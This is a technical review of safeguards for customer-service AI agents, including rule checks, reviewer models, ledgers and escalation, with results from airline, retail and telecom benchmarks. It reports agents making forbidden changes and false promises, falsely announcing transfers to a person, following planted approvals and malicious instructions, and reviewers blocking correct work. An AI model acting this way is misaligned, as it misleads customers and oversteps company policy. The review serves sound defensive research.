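Simple code found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. A more capable model made fewer such mistakes, but six of its 91 rules still read an argument that the tool didn't have. Other rules are well formed but wrong. One rule from the development phase would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in conversations that had ended correctly. Yu and colleagues discovered this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. Any company with chat logs could do the same before switching on a new rule.

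After these repairs, the rules reduced violations by an agent running on a mid-sized open model from 66.3% of its attempted changes to 2.6% in airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. The 66.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. On a more permissive reading, the airline violation rate without the rules was 36.8%, so two careful people coding the same policy could disagree about nearly half of the violations.

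In the system by Anand and colleagues, one model translates a manual into formal rules and another writes test cases from the same manual. The system then revises any rules that conflict with the test cases. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may still miss some requirements even when they match the test cases.

Steps that each comply with a policy can still break it together. If a rule caps each goodwill voucher at $100, an agent can issue three to the same customer and pass the check every time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, one of four such failures. To prevent it, the rule has to add the customer's earlier vouchers to the new request.

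### LEANGUARD and its 45 rules

LEANGUARD, the system by Sankar and colleagues, can use such history. Its rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs by computer. A model drafted the rules from the three τ²-bench policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The final set has 45 rules covering 43 tools in 583 lines.

A rule can be a permit, a requirement or a prohibition. For each call, the software finds the rules that apply and decides as follows:

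allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no rule produces an error)

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule prohibits refunds on tickets older than 24 hours, and a booking has no purchase date. The test "older than 24 hours" cannot be true, so careless code might allow the refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing date as an error and refuses the refund.

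A rule can also require that something happened earlier in the conversation. For example, it can require the agent to read a booking before cancelling it, a step GPT 5.4 often skipped.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies its rules exactly as formally defined. The proof excludes a class of programming errors, but it doesn't show that the rules match the airline's policy.

The researchers tested five Qwen models, all small enough to run on modest hardware, on 278 tasks each. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LEANGUARD the number was necessarily zero, because it enforces the same rules that were used to count forbidden changes.

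The rule checks lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when agents were told only that a blocked call had not run. When agents were also told which rule they had broken and given a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining gap from 72.7% could be due to chance. Hints also cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents stopped repeating the same request. Even with hints, success on retail tasks fell by 7.9 points, while success on airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. A company that builds rule checks should put some work into the wording of its refusals.

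Checks on tool calls do not cover what the agent writes. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues exposed agents to malicious instructions. For customer-service and travel attacks that needed only a harmful reply, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. The successful attacks on customer-service agents included false statements of company policy, the same kind of harm as in the Air Canada case.

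### Rules in the prompt compared with enforcement outside the agent

Millstone and colleagues tested how much this kind of enforcement adds to written instructions. They work at Redpanda, a software company that has its own production version of it. Their agents worked on simulated copies of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. One group of agents had a minimal prompt, a second had a prompt with six rules on handling data, and a third had the same rules plus a program between the agent and its tools. The program could refuse a call, narrow a search, or remove protected fields from a record before the agent received it.

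The full experiment had 71 tasks and 3,621 trials, including some narrower comparisons. The table gives the average results for four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

| Outcome | Minimal prompt | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules plus outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained a protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
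| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the allowed work without a leak or forbidden change | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made agents much more discreet in their answers but barely changed what the agents read. The row on forbidden changes is probably the most relevant to a customer-service company. Written rules prevented about a third of these changes, and outside enforcement prevented all of them.

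The gap between 57.6% and 0.2% exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some scenarios had many more variants than others. When the researchers gave each scenario equal weight, enforcement reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). They also found a fault in the simulated software that affected 116 trials, but excluding those trials hardly changed the result.

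The fall in completed requests from 79.1% to 60.9% partly reflects correct behavior, because the program was supposed to refuse or hold the request in 12 of the 71 tasks. Agents with enforcement completed 90% of attempts at the only five tasks that should have passed through unchanged, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a program would obstruct ordinary customers.

Removing data before the agent reads it is useful in customer service too. An airline agent can't reveal a full card number it never received, but it may still guess some of the missing data. In four trials with enforcement, agents gave a protected email address they had worked out from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format.

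### What the customer agreed to

A customer's explicit agreement is harder to check in code. Suppose two passengers hold business-class tickets. One has read the details and agreed to cancel, and the other has only asked what cancelling would involve. If the agent requests a cancellation for both, the calls have the same form and the records support both. Code that checks only the call and the booking must treat them alike, so it either allows a cancellation that one passenger never agreed to or blocks one that the other wants. ToolGuard has this limitation because its functions receive no chat history.

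Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy concern procedure, including consent, earlier lookups, summaries and the order of steps. Code can still check some of these requirements, because a log of tool calls is enough to verify lookups and much of the ordering. Consent is harder to check because it is in the conversation. Searching messages for phrases such as "yes" or "I confirm" would miss "go ahead, then" and accept "yes, if it's free".

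A better solution is to collect consent outside the free text. In the LEANGUARD design, the customer confirms on a screen that shows the exact action, and the confirmation works only once and only for that action. A company with an app or chat window could do this with a button, though email and telephone support would need something else. The benchmark has no confirmation screen, so Sankar and colleagues used another language model instead. That model sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the most the customer was willing to pay.

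### LedgerAgent's recorded state

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts an agent has looked up in a separate ledger. Otherwise, in a long conversation, these facts are spread among dozens of messages and tool results, and the model may use an old or wrong one. Whenever the agent successfully reads a record, code saves the result under a fixed label, such as "reservations" followed by the booking number. Code adds the whole ledger to the prompt before each model call. It also checks proposed changes against the ledger, using 28 hand-written rules across the airline, retail and telecom settings.

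The ledger records only what the company's software returned from a lookup, so the agent's own claims don't count as evidence. If the agent changes a booking, it has to read the booking again before the ledger reflects the change.

In one of the published conversations, which is similar to our passenger's case, a simulated customer with an uninsured basic economy ticket demanded a refund, said she would not accept "no", and asked for a voucher if cash was impossible. The agent read the booking, which showed no grounds for cancelling, and requested the cancellation anyway. The rule check blocked the request. The agent then explained the policy and kept to it when she asked to add insurance retroactively.

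In another conversation, the action check came too late for the customer. A shopper wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although he had paid with a gift card. The agent said it would refund the Mastercard and asked him to confirm. It requested the refund only after he agreed, and the check blocked it because the policy required the original payment method or an existing gift card. The check kept the money from going to the wrong place, but the agent had already made a promise it could not keep. Running the same rule before the agent asked for confirmation would have avoided this.

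Uddin and colleagues compared three models with and without LedgerAgent:

| Model | Airline PASS^4 | Retail PASS^4 | Telecom PASS^4 | Telecom average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.0% → 52.0% | 24.6% → 41.2% | 71.9% → 64.0% | 90.8% → 76.5% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% → 56.0% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 50.9% → 62.3% | 80.3% → 75.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 36.0% → 40.0% | 7.0% → 21.1% | 53.5% → 58.8% | 81.8% → 74.8% |

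The airline and retail gains are substantial. In telecom, two of the three models became more consistent, but average success fell for all three. One possible reason is that telecom customers can change settings on their own phones, which leaves the ledger out of date until the agent checks again.

The ledger seems to help even without rule checks. In a fourth setting, telehealth, LedgerAgent had no rule checks, and the mean of average success and PASS^4 still rose for all three models. That setting has only 20 tasks, so this is weak evidence.

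LedgerAgent only partly solves the consent problem. It can establish that the agent read the booking and what the booking contained, but its ledger doesn't record what the customer agreed to. It is also more lenient than LEANGUARD about missing information, since an absent record blocks the call only if a rule specifically demands evidence.

Rule checks also cannot prevent most of the remaining failures. In 70.3% of these failures, the agent never made a tool call that the task required. Often it looked up the right records, met an obstacle such as a restriction on payment methods, and transferred the customer to a human even though the policy still allowed it to continue.

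## A second model that reviews replies and actions

Unlike a rule check, a reviewer can judge the agent's replies and whether a passenger agreed to a cancellation, because it is a language model that reads the conversation. Ordinary code holds back the agent's proposed reply or action, sends it to the reviewer and acts on the verdict. The reviewer may be a different model from the agent, or a second call to the same model with different instructions.

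### What the reviewer reads and decides

A reviewer needs the proposed reply or action, the policy, the conversation so far and the results of the agent's tool calls. Suppose the agent drafts a refusal to our bereaved passenger. The reservation shows the reviewer that the ticket is uninsured, the policy shows that this matters, and the conversation shows whether the passenger asked for an exception.

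The reviewer's instructions should define what counts as evidence. The reviewer can accept a passenger's own words as evidence that they agreed to a change, but it should require a result from the company's software to establish that their ticket is insured.

The reviewer also has to be told whether the action it is checking has run yet. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had one GPT-4o instance review another's tool calls before they ran. The reviewer kept marking correct calls as incomplete because they had no results yet, which caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. The rate fell to 8% after they explicitly instructed the reviewer to treat a tool call as complete even without a result or an explanation to the user.

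A reviewer can pass a proposal, block it with a correction, or send the case to an employee. A useful correction, like a useful refusal from a rule check, keeps the agent from repeating the same request. Some designs also let the reviewer write a replacement call or ask the customer a question.

Reviewing replies differs from reviewing actions. A tool call takes effect when the software runs it, while a reply takes effect when the customer reads it. A tool call also has a fixed format and usually concerns one identifiable part of the policy, whereas a single sentence in a reply may contain several claims and a promise. An agent sends many more replies than it changes records, so reviewing only the changes requires far fewer reviews, and the best-documented reviewer for customer service works this way.

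### How PolicyGuard works

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, checks every tool call that would change a record, but not calls that only look something up.

The preparation happens once for each policy. A language model sorts the tools into those that change records and those that don't. For each tool that changes records, it writes a checklist of fixed limits, such as a maximum of five passengers, and steps the agent must complete before using the tool. Each step has a note on how to verify it. Before a booking, for example, the agent must have offered insurance, and the conversation must show the customer's answer. Another model call compares each checklist with the policy and corrects it.

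The researchers checked the finished airline checklists by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, 34 appeared exactly, eight partly and one not at all. The missing requirement forbids changing cabins after the passenger has flown part of the trip. The checklists also listed three free bags for some customers who get four under the policy. PolicyGuard therefore also gives the reviewer the full policy, with instructions to treat it as authoritative and the checklist as a guide.

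When the agent requests a change, the reviewer marks each item as met or not met, and only then gives its verdict. If our passenger's agent wrongly requested a cancellation, the review could go like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has identified the passenger | Profile lookup | Met |
| The passenger has given a reason | The passenger's message | Met |
| The passenger has not flown any part of the trip | The reservation | Met |
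| The policy allows this cancellation | The reservation: economy, three weeks old, uninsured, flight still operating | Not met |
| The passenger saw the details and said yes | Nothing in the conversation | Not met |

The reviewer then blocks the call and writes one to three sentences to the agent. Here it could write that the ticket doesn't qualify for a refund, and that the agent should explain this and transfer the passenger to an employee. The code removes the blocked call from the conversation record and gives the agent the message as an error, without showing the customer either one.

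### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with three agents, each reviewed by its own model. They compared it with ToolGuard (the generated code checks described earlier) and with a reviewer that had the policy but no checklist. The table gives PASS^4 on the 50 airline tasks.

| Agent and reviewer | No safeguard | ToolGuard | Reviewer with policy only | Reviewer with policy and checklist |
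|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

Compared with no safeguard, PolicyGuard raised the scores of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 points each and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 6. With PolicyGuard, all three agents reliably refused on all 24 refusal tasks. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only on refusals, each going from 18 reliable refusals to 24 while completing no more of the 26 action tasks than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained one refusal and two completed actions.

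ToolGuard did worse mainly because it blocked too much. It stopped 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. As a result, Claude lost most of its reliable completions and Gemini's fell from 6 to 3. PolicyGuard's corrections also seem more useful to the agent. In action tasks, ToolGuard lengthened conversations by about four to six turns on average, and PolicyGuard by two to four.

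PolicyGuard also reduced the number of changes that agents made without a required lookup. The share fell most for Claude, from 15% to 4%. For GPT 5.4 it fell only from 34% to 29%, even though the reviewer has instructions to look for this omission.

Using the cheaper GPT 5.4-mini to review GPT 5.4 gave half of the gain. PASS^4 was 52%, with 22 reliable refusals and four reliable completions. That is no better than ToolGuard's overall score for the same agent. When GPT 5.4-mini was both agent and reviewer, PASS^4 rose from 20% to 36%, probably because a weaker agent makes more mistakes for a reviewer to catch.

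### How much 50 tasks can establish

Each task counts for two points of PASS^4, so Claude's 6-point gain represents three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT 5.4's gain runs from 2 to 24 points, and for Gemini's from 0 to 26. The researchers ran Claude four more times with and without the reviewer. Over all eight attempts, its average success rate was 4 points higher with the reviewer, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

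Combining the three agents gives a clearer answer. In 25 cases, an agent passed a task reliably either only with PolicyGuard or only without it. PolicyGuard won 20 of these and lost five. The test statistic is

Z = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. The p-value is probably somewhat too small, because the three agents faced the same 50 tasks and the calculation treats their results as independent.

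Nearly all the evidence for PolicyGuard comes from refusals, where it won 13 cases and lost none. On action tasks it won seven and lost five, which could easily be chance. So the data support the claim that this reviewer makes airline agents refuse more reliably, but not that it helps them complete permitted changes, though it doesn't seem to obstruct them much overall.

The checklist's value is also uncertain. It added 4 to 10 points over the policy alone, but the interval excludes zero only for GPT 5.4.

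### What a checker cannot know from the call alone

Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by removing the messages between customer and agent from the reviewer's input, leaving the policy, the earlier tool calls and their results. They used GPT 5.4 and the reviewer without a checklist. The success rate on action tasks fell from 26% to zero (0 of 104 attempts). Average success on refusal tasks rose from 96% to 99%, as one would expect from a reviewer that can never find the customer's consent.

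Even the 26% is poor. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that GPT 5.4 succeeded in 43% of these attempts with no reviewer and 44% with the full version of PolicyGuard. A reviewer that reads everything but has only the raw policy to guide it can still do considerable harm.

The PolicyGuard paper also proves that a checker seeing only the call must sometimes be wrong, because the same call can be right after one conversation and wrong after another. The two business-class passengers in the previous section are an example.

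The general result measures the cost of the missing information. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and Y the correct verdict, which is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the call complies, given both the call and the history. The checker sees only A and states a probability g(A). Its penalty is the squared difference between g(A) and Y, known as the Brier score. The lowest average penalty it can achieve is

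E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra uncertainty from not seeing the history, and it depends on how much p varies between histories that lead to the same call.

Suppose 80% of the customers for whom an agent requests a business-class cancellation have agreed to it. A perfect checker that sees the conversation can identify who agreed, so the first term is zero. Without the conversation, its best estimate of the probability that a customer agreed is always 0.8, and the second term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It can then allow every request and be wrong for 20% of these customers, or block every request and be wrong for 80%. A better model or more computing time would not change these error rates.

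How often this matters depends on the policy. The two thirds of airline requirements mentioned earlier are the 29 of 43 that depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. According to the paper's list, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, such as whether a passenger has flown part of the trip, and a rule check can do that lookup itself. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and agent wrote.

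### When the reviewer is wrong

The proof concerns the information available to a checker, and a reviewer with the whole conversation can still misjudge it. Kang and colleagues examined individual cases and found two invalid changes that PolicyGuard had approved in refusal tasks. In one, the reviewer accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it accepted a false claim that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls. The reviewer had applied its rule about evidence to the customer's claims but not to the agent's.

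The reviewer also blocked correct changes by reading the checklist too literally. A customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini reviewer rejected this because it was not the single word "yes". Gemini had completed that task in all four attempts without a reviewer, but only once with a reviewer. In another task, the reviewer demanded a formal offer of insurance to a customer who had already declined it, and successful attempts fell from four to two.

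GPT 5.4 resisted manipulation better with PolicyGuard than without it in the tests described earlier. With PolicyGuard, it reliably refused 21 of 24 requests when customers claimed a supervisor's approval, 23 when they claimed to have passed an identity check, and 22 when the records contained a planted approval. The last result may not hold against a cleverer note in the records, because the reviewer is instructed to trust tool results.

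Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how these mistakes balance its catches. Suppose a share e of the agent's proposals are wrong, the reviewer leads to a correction of a share f of those, and it spoils a share s of the correct ones. The success rate then changes by

e·f − (1 − e)·s,

which is positive only if f/s is greater than (1 − e)/e. For an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong proposal as to spoil a correct one. For an agent that is wrong 30% of the time, a little over twice as likely is enough.

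Ta and colleagues proposed measuring these two rates, and reported that their best reviewer fixed 36.8% of errors and spoiled 11.7% of correct answers. They call this ratio of about three to one favorable. But the agent alone was right about 91% of the time on the main part of that test, so a reviewer with these rates would have reduced its accuracy to about 84%. They instead report a small rise to 91.8%, so the percentages must measure something other than what the paper states. Measuring the two rates is a good idea, but a company should calculate them from its own conversations.

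### Why it barely helped in retail and telecom

Outside the airline tasks, PolicyGuard barely improved results. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and reviewer, PASS^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, a gain of one task out of 114 in each. A reviewer given only the raw policy lowered PASS^4 to 54.4% in retail and 14.9% in telecom.

The retail tasks leave a reviewer little to catch. By the paper's count, only seven of the 114 call for a refusal, and GPT 5.4 already handled six of those reliably. The telecom tasks left plenty of room to improve, but mostly in steps the reviewer does not check. An agent repairing a phone connection spends its time telling the customer which settings to check and change. PolicyGuard never reviews these instructions because they are ordinary text, and some repairs involve no change to the company's records.

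Ta and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an older experiment with GPT-4o, using a reviewer that was not limited to record changes. Average success rose from 41% to 64% in telecom but barely changed in airline and retail. They changed too many other things for a direct comparison, but the result fits the idea that telecom agents need help between changes to records.

Lookups may be worth reviewing too. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the retail tasks. Each tool call was randomly assigned, with equal odds, either to run at once or to be reviewed first by a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. Because each call was randomized separately, the researchers could estimate which types of call benefit from review.

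For GPT-5 nano, reviewing lookups and reviewing changes each made the task more likely to succeed. Among changes, the benefit was clear for cancelling orders and exchanging items, but not for changing the payment method. Among lookups, it was clear for identifying the customer and reading order details. An agent that opens the wrong order will probably go on to change that order, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average but helped when the agent was reading account details.

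These results don't apply directly to PolicyGuard, where the agent and reviewer were the same model. GPT-6 Luna could write its own calls, so some of the benefit may come from a better model doing part of the work. The researchers also estimated many effects without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The method is still good for a company with enough traffic to randomise reviews in the same way and keep only those that help.

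### Promises in words

Kang and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap in PolicyGuard. An agent can promise a refund without calling any tool, and the reviewer will never check the promise. Air Canada's and Cursor's chatbots both did damage through their replies, not through tool calls. If the agent told our passenger that they could claim the money back within 90 days of the flight, PolicyGuard would not stop it.

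The remedy is to review replies before the customer sees them. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, did this for an assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. Their system holds each draft, including the spoken reply and any tool calls, and runs 25 coded checks on it. A language model then reviews the doubtful findings and can dismiss them, but it can't overrule findings that the code marks as certain. It also can't add objections of its own, which keeps an overly strict model from blocking drafts with unfounded objections.

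Two of the code checks would suit customer service well. One works like the log comparison in the previous section and rejects "I have closed all windows" if no command to close them exists. The other sends a draft back if it says that something is impossible and the assistant never made a lookup that could have answered the question. For the airline, this would catch an agent that refuses a cancellation without reading the booking.

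With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the system's average success rate on 30 hidden test tasks was 66.7%, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. It completed 53.3% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, a difference of only one task. The system did best where code could look up the answer and worst where the assistant had to recognise that a request was ambiguous.

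Neither of the two checks would catch the 90-day promise, because it isn't a claim that something has happened. To catch it, the reviewer has to compare it with the airline's policy, as in the support checks described earlier. None of these experiments measured how often a reviewer catches a false promise to a customer, and τ²-bench's scoring is poorly suited to measuring this. A company would have to test it itself, in the way described for support checks.

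### From checking one action to guiding the conversation

A review just before an action can also come too late to fix earlier mistakes. If a telecom agent tells a customer to reset their phone before diagnosing the fault, blocking a later change to the account doesn't undo the reset. Kang and colleagues' later paper therefore introduces PolicyGuide, which advises the agent before it answers each customer message.

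A model first turns the policy into a workflow graph, a map of steps with arrows showing which steps may come next. A step can be a question to the customer, a lookup, a decision or permission to make a change. For a flight booking, the steps in order are identifying the customer, searching for flights, offering insurance, confirming and booking. The researchers compared each graph with the policy by hand but didn't edit the graphs.

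The reviewer keeps a list of the customer's open requests and where each one stands in the graph. When a message arrives, the reviewer starts from the recorded position, moves past each step that the evidence shows is complete, and sends the agent advice on what to do at the first incomplete step. Ordinary code stores the positions, so the reviewer doesn't have to work them out again from a long conversation. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the code blocks the call and runs the reviewer again to get new advice.

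PASS^4 with GPT 5.4 as both agent and reviewer was as follows:

| Setting | No reviewer | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average across the three settings rose from 42% without a reviewer to 62% with PolicyGuide. The 42-point gain in telecom (95% interval 32 to 53) is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The retail gain and PolicyGuide's 4-point lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks are both indistinguishable from zero.

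This pattern matches how often each policy fixes the order of steps. Kang and colleagues counted such requirements and found 27 of 50 in the telecom policy, two of 43 in airline and one of 28 in retail. A workflow graph is most useful to a company whose procedures have to be done in a set order.

On a 40-task subset of telecom, the graph helped more when a reviewer used it than when the agent had it in its own prompt. PASS^4 was 25% without help, 33% with the graph in the agent's prompt, 35% when a reviewer advised the agent from the plain policy, and 68% when the reviewer used the graph. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered the score from 58% to 35%. Kang and colleagues had likewise found that PolicyGuard helped more than asking the agent to check its own actions.

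PolicyGuide gives up some strictness in return. On airline tasks, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuide reliably completed nine of the 26 actions, up from five with PolicyGuard, but refused 22 of the 24 forbidden requests instead of all 24. PolicyGuide also blocks early changes only once per customer message. When the researchers forced agents to repeat a blocked call at 13 saved points in airline conversations, the repeated call went through every time. A company that needs a firm barrier should keep a rule check behind PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide is also slow, with conversations taking more than five times as long.

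PolicyGuide can also let false promises through to the customer. The reviewer advises the agent before it writes a reply, and good advice should make a false promise less likely, but nobody checks the reply before the customer reads it.

Many lapses in procedure also don't show up in the final records. Kang and colleagues checked 160 telecom attempts made with PolicyGuide against a list of required steps and their order. The agent reached the correct result in 142 of them but followed the full procedure in only 90. Without a reviewer, it followed the full procedure in 28.

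All 18 attempts that ended in the wrong result involved a transfer to a human employee. In ten, the reviewer told the agent to transfer the customer although the policy still offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent told the customer that a transfer was necessary and then never made it.

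## Handing the conversation to a person

Escalation can fail like any other layer, as PolicyGuide's mishandled telecom transfers showed. It is harder to judge than the others because it serves two purposes.

Escalation as a safeguard means that the company's software transfers the conversation to a person when it detects that the agent is stuck or unsure, or that the stakes are too high for a machine to decide. The company can measure how often the software fails to transfer a conversation that needed a person, and how often it transfers one that didn't.

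Escalation as an entitlement starts when the customer asks for it. Our passenger may still want an employee after the agent has correctly declined the refund, and a correct refusal is no reason to keep them in the chat. A company that counts such requests as failures will be tempted to build an agent that politely declines over and over without mentioning that the customer can talk to a person.

### What should start a handover

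| Trigger | What can detect it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | A button, or a model that reads typed requests | The agent offers more help instead |
| A fixed subject, such as a death or suspected fraud | A model that reads the conversation | The customer mentions it only indirectly |
| A rule check or reviewer blocks the agent | Ordinary code | A transfer when the agent could have corrected itself |
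| Repeated failure, such as the same block twice | Ordinary code that keeps count | A limit set too high or too low |
| Signs of distress | A model that reads the conversation | Missing people who write calmly |

Code should handle as many requests for a person as it can. A button for reaching a person works even when the agent's model has misunderstood the conversation. Typed requests need a model to recognize them, because customers write things like "is anyone real there?" If the model's classification is uncertain, the software can show the button.

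A single block is usually a weak reason to transfer, because agents often recover once they know which rule they broke. A reasonable default is to allow one corrected attempt and transfer if the same block recurs. Our passenger's case is an exception, because only an employee can grant the request and further attempts by the agent would waste the passenger's time. The refusal message from the rule check can include the fact that the request needs an employee.

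Ordinary code should also make the transfer and send the message announcing it, so that the agent cannot tell a customer that a colleague is coming when nobody is.

### What the employee needs to see

The employee needs the transcript, the records the agent consulted and the reason for the handover. For our passenger, the note on top of the transcript could read:

> **Reason:** customer reports a death in the family and asks for a refund.
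> **Records read:** reservation (economy, bought three weeks ago, no insurance, flight operating); cancellation rules.
> **Changes made:** none. The rule check blocked one cancellation request.
> **Told the customer:** the ticket is non-refundable; an employee will look at the case.
> **To decide:** whether to make an exception.

Code can fill in the records, the changes and the blocked request from the log of tool calls. That log has to be separate from the conversation the agent works from. PolicyGuard deletes blocked calls from the agent's conversation, so an employee who saw only that conversation wouldn't know the agent had tried to cancel the ticket.

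The line on what the agent told the customer is easy to leave out. If the agent promised a refund, an employee who doesn't know about the promise can't honour or correct it. For a disputed bank transfer, the note should also give the time of the customer's first message, because the bank's legal duties may start then.

### Executing, asking or refusing

Most automatic guards label an action safe or unsafe, so a payment with no amount gets the same label as the theft of a password. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to execute each action an office assistant proposes, ask a person about it, or refuse it.

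The researchers had an agent carry out tasks in eight real business programs, including a help desk, a chat system and a health records system, and added actions from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled all 9,203 actions using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers resolved conflicting labels and checked the whole test set themselves. They then trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen on about five sixths of the actions.

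For each action, the model gives a probability to each answer. If "refuse" is the most probable, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and runs the action only if q reaches a threshold τ that the company sets. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.25 for refusing. Then q is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The action runs if τ is 0.5 and goes to a person if τ is 0.7. Moving τ never turns a refusal into an action.

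A company can therefore use one model with different thresholds. In the experiments, the threshold that best balanced needless questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for the help desk. An airline could require more certainty for refunds than for seat changes.

The results on the 1,436 test actions were as follows:

| Model | Correct answers | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Harmful actions refused |
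|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91% | 5% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 14% | 15% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 9% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 8% | 27% | 52% |

This comparison favours Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the larger models had only a prompt. On an email program excluded from its training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5, or nine of 198 actions. There, it asked needlessly more often than Claude (16% against 12%), but was much less likely to act when it should have asked (8% against 21%). The results still suggest that a general model with a good prompt is mediocre at deciding when to ask, and that a small, cheap model can learn a company's standards. The check added about 1.6 seconds to each action.

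Chen and colleagues' assistant asks its own user, who usually has authority over the files in question. In customer service, the assistant would have to ask someone other than the customer, since an airline passenger, for example, has no authority over the airline's refunds.

Who should get a question depends on why the agent needs to ask it. If a detail is missing, or it's unclear which of two bookings to change, the passenger can answer. If the agent has assumed something about a booking without checking, it should look the booking up instead of asking anyone. An irreversible change needs the passenger's confirmation, and perhaps an employee's approval above a certain sum. If the passenger claims that a supervisor has already approved a refund, only the company can confirm it. "Ask" should therefore be split into "ask the passenger" and "ask an employee", since only the second takes up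 an employee's time.

### NatWest's triage agent

Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *HELPING CUSTOMERS IN DISTRESS*, describe an agent they built at the British bank NatWest solely to hand customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments to a specialist team. The agent asks questions and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a disputed payment or inconclusive before handing the customer over. A separate model looks for reasons to end the chat early, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's direct phone line.

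The researchers tested the agent on about 3,000 simulated customers based on transcripts of real phone calls. It classified cases 20.0% (Claude Sonnet 3) to 30.6% (GPT-5) more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the model. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%, which is probably the better guide because real people typed the messages. The paper gives only these relative gains, so we can't tell what share of customers would still reach the wrong team.

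The model that detects when a customer needs a handover had precision and recall above 90% in all the main scenarios. Precision is the share of its handovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of customers needing a handover whom it found. Atreya and colleagues measured both with a set of trigger phrases, which are easier to recognise than a frightened customer who writes in short, ordinary sentences.

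Precision also depends on how common conversations that need a handover are. Suppose they make up half of the test set and the model scores 90% on both measures. It then wrongly flags 10 of every 100 conversations that don't need a handover. If only 200 of a day's 10,000 live conversations need one, the same model would find 180 of them and wrongly transfer 980 other customers, so its precision would fall to about 16%. The mix in NatWest's test may have been closer to real traffic than this half-and-half split, but a company should always measure false transfers on ordinary conversations.

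Tests of GPT-4.1 as a rater give another reason for caution about distress. The researchers compared its yes-or-no ratings of conversations with those of the experts. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where coin tosses would agree half the time. Rating how the agent behaved is a different task from spotting a vulnerable customer, but both depend on judging how someone feels from what they type.

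NatWest's filters also reject messages in languages other than English. Someone who has just lost their savings and writes in Polish needs a route to a person that doesn't depend on passing those filters.

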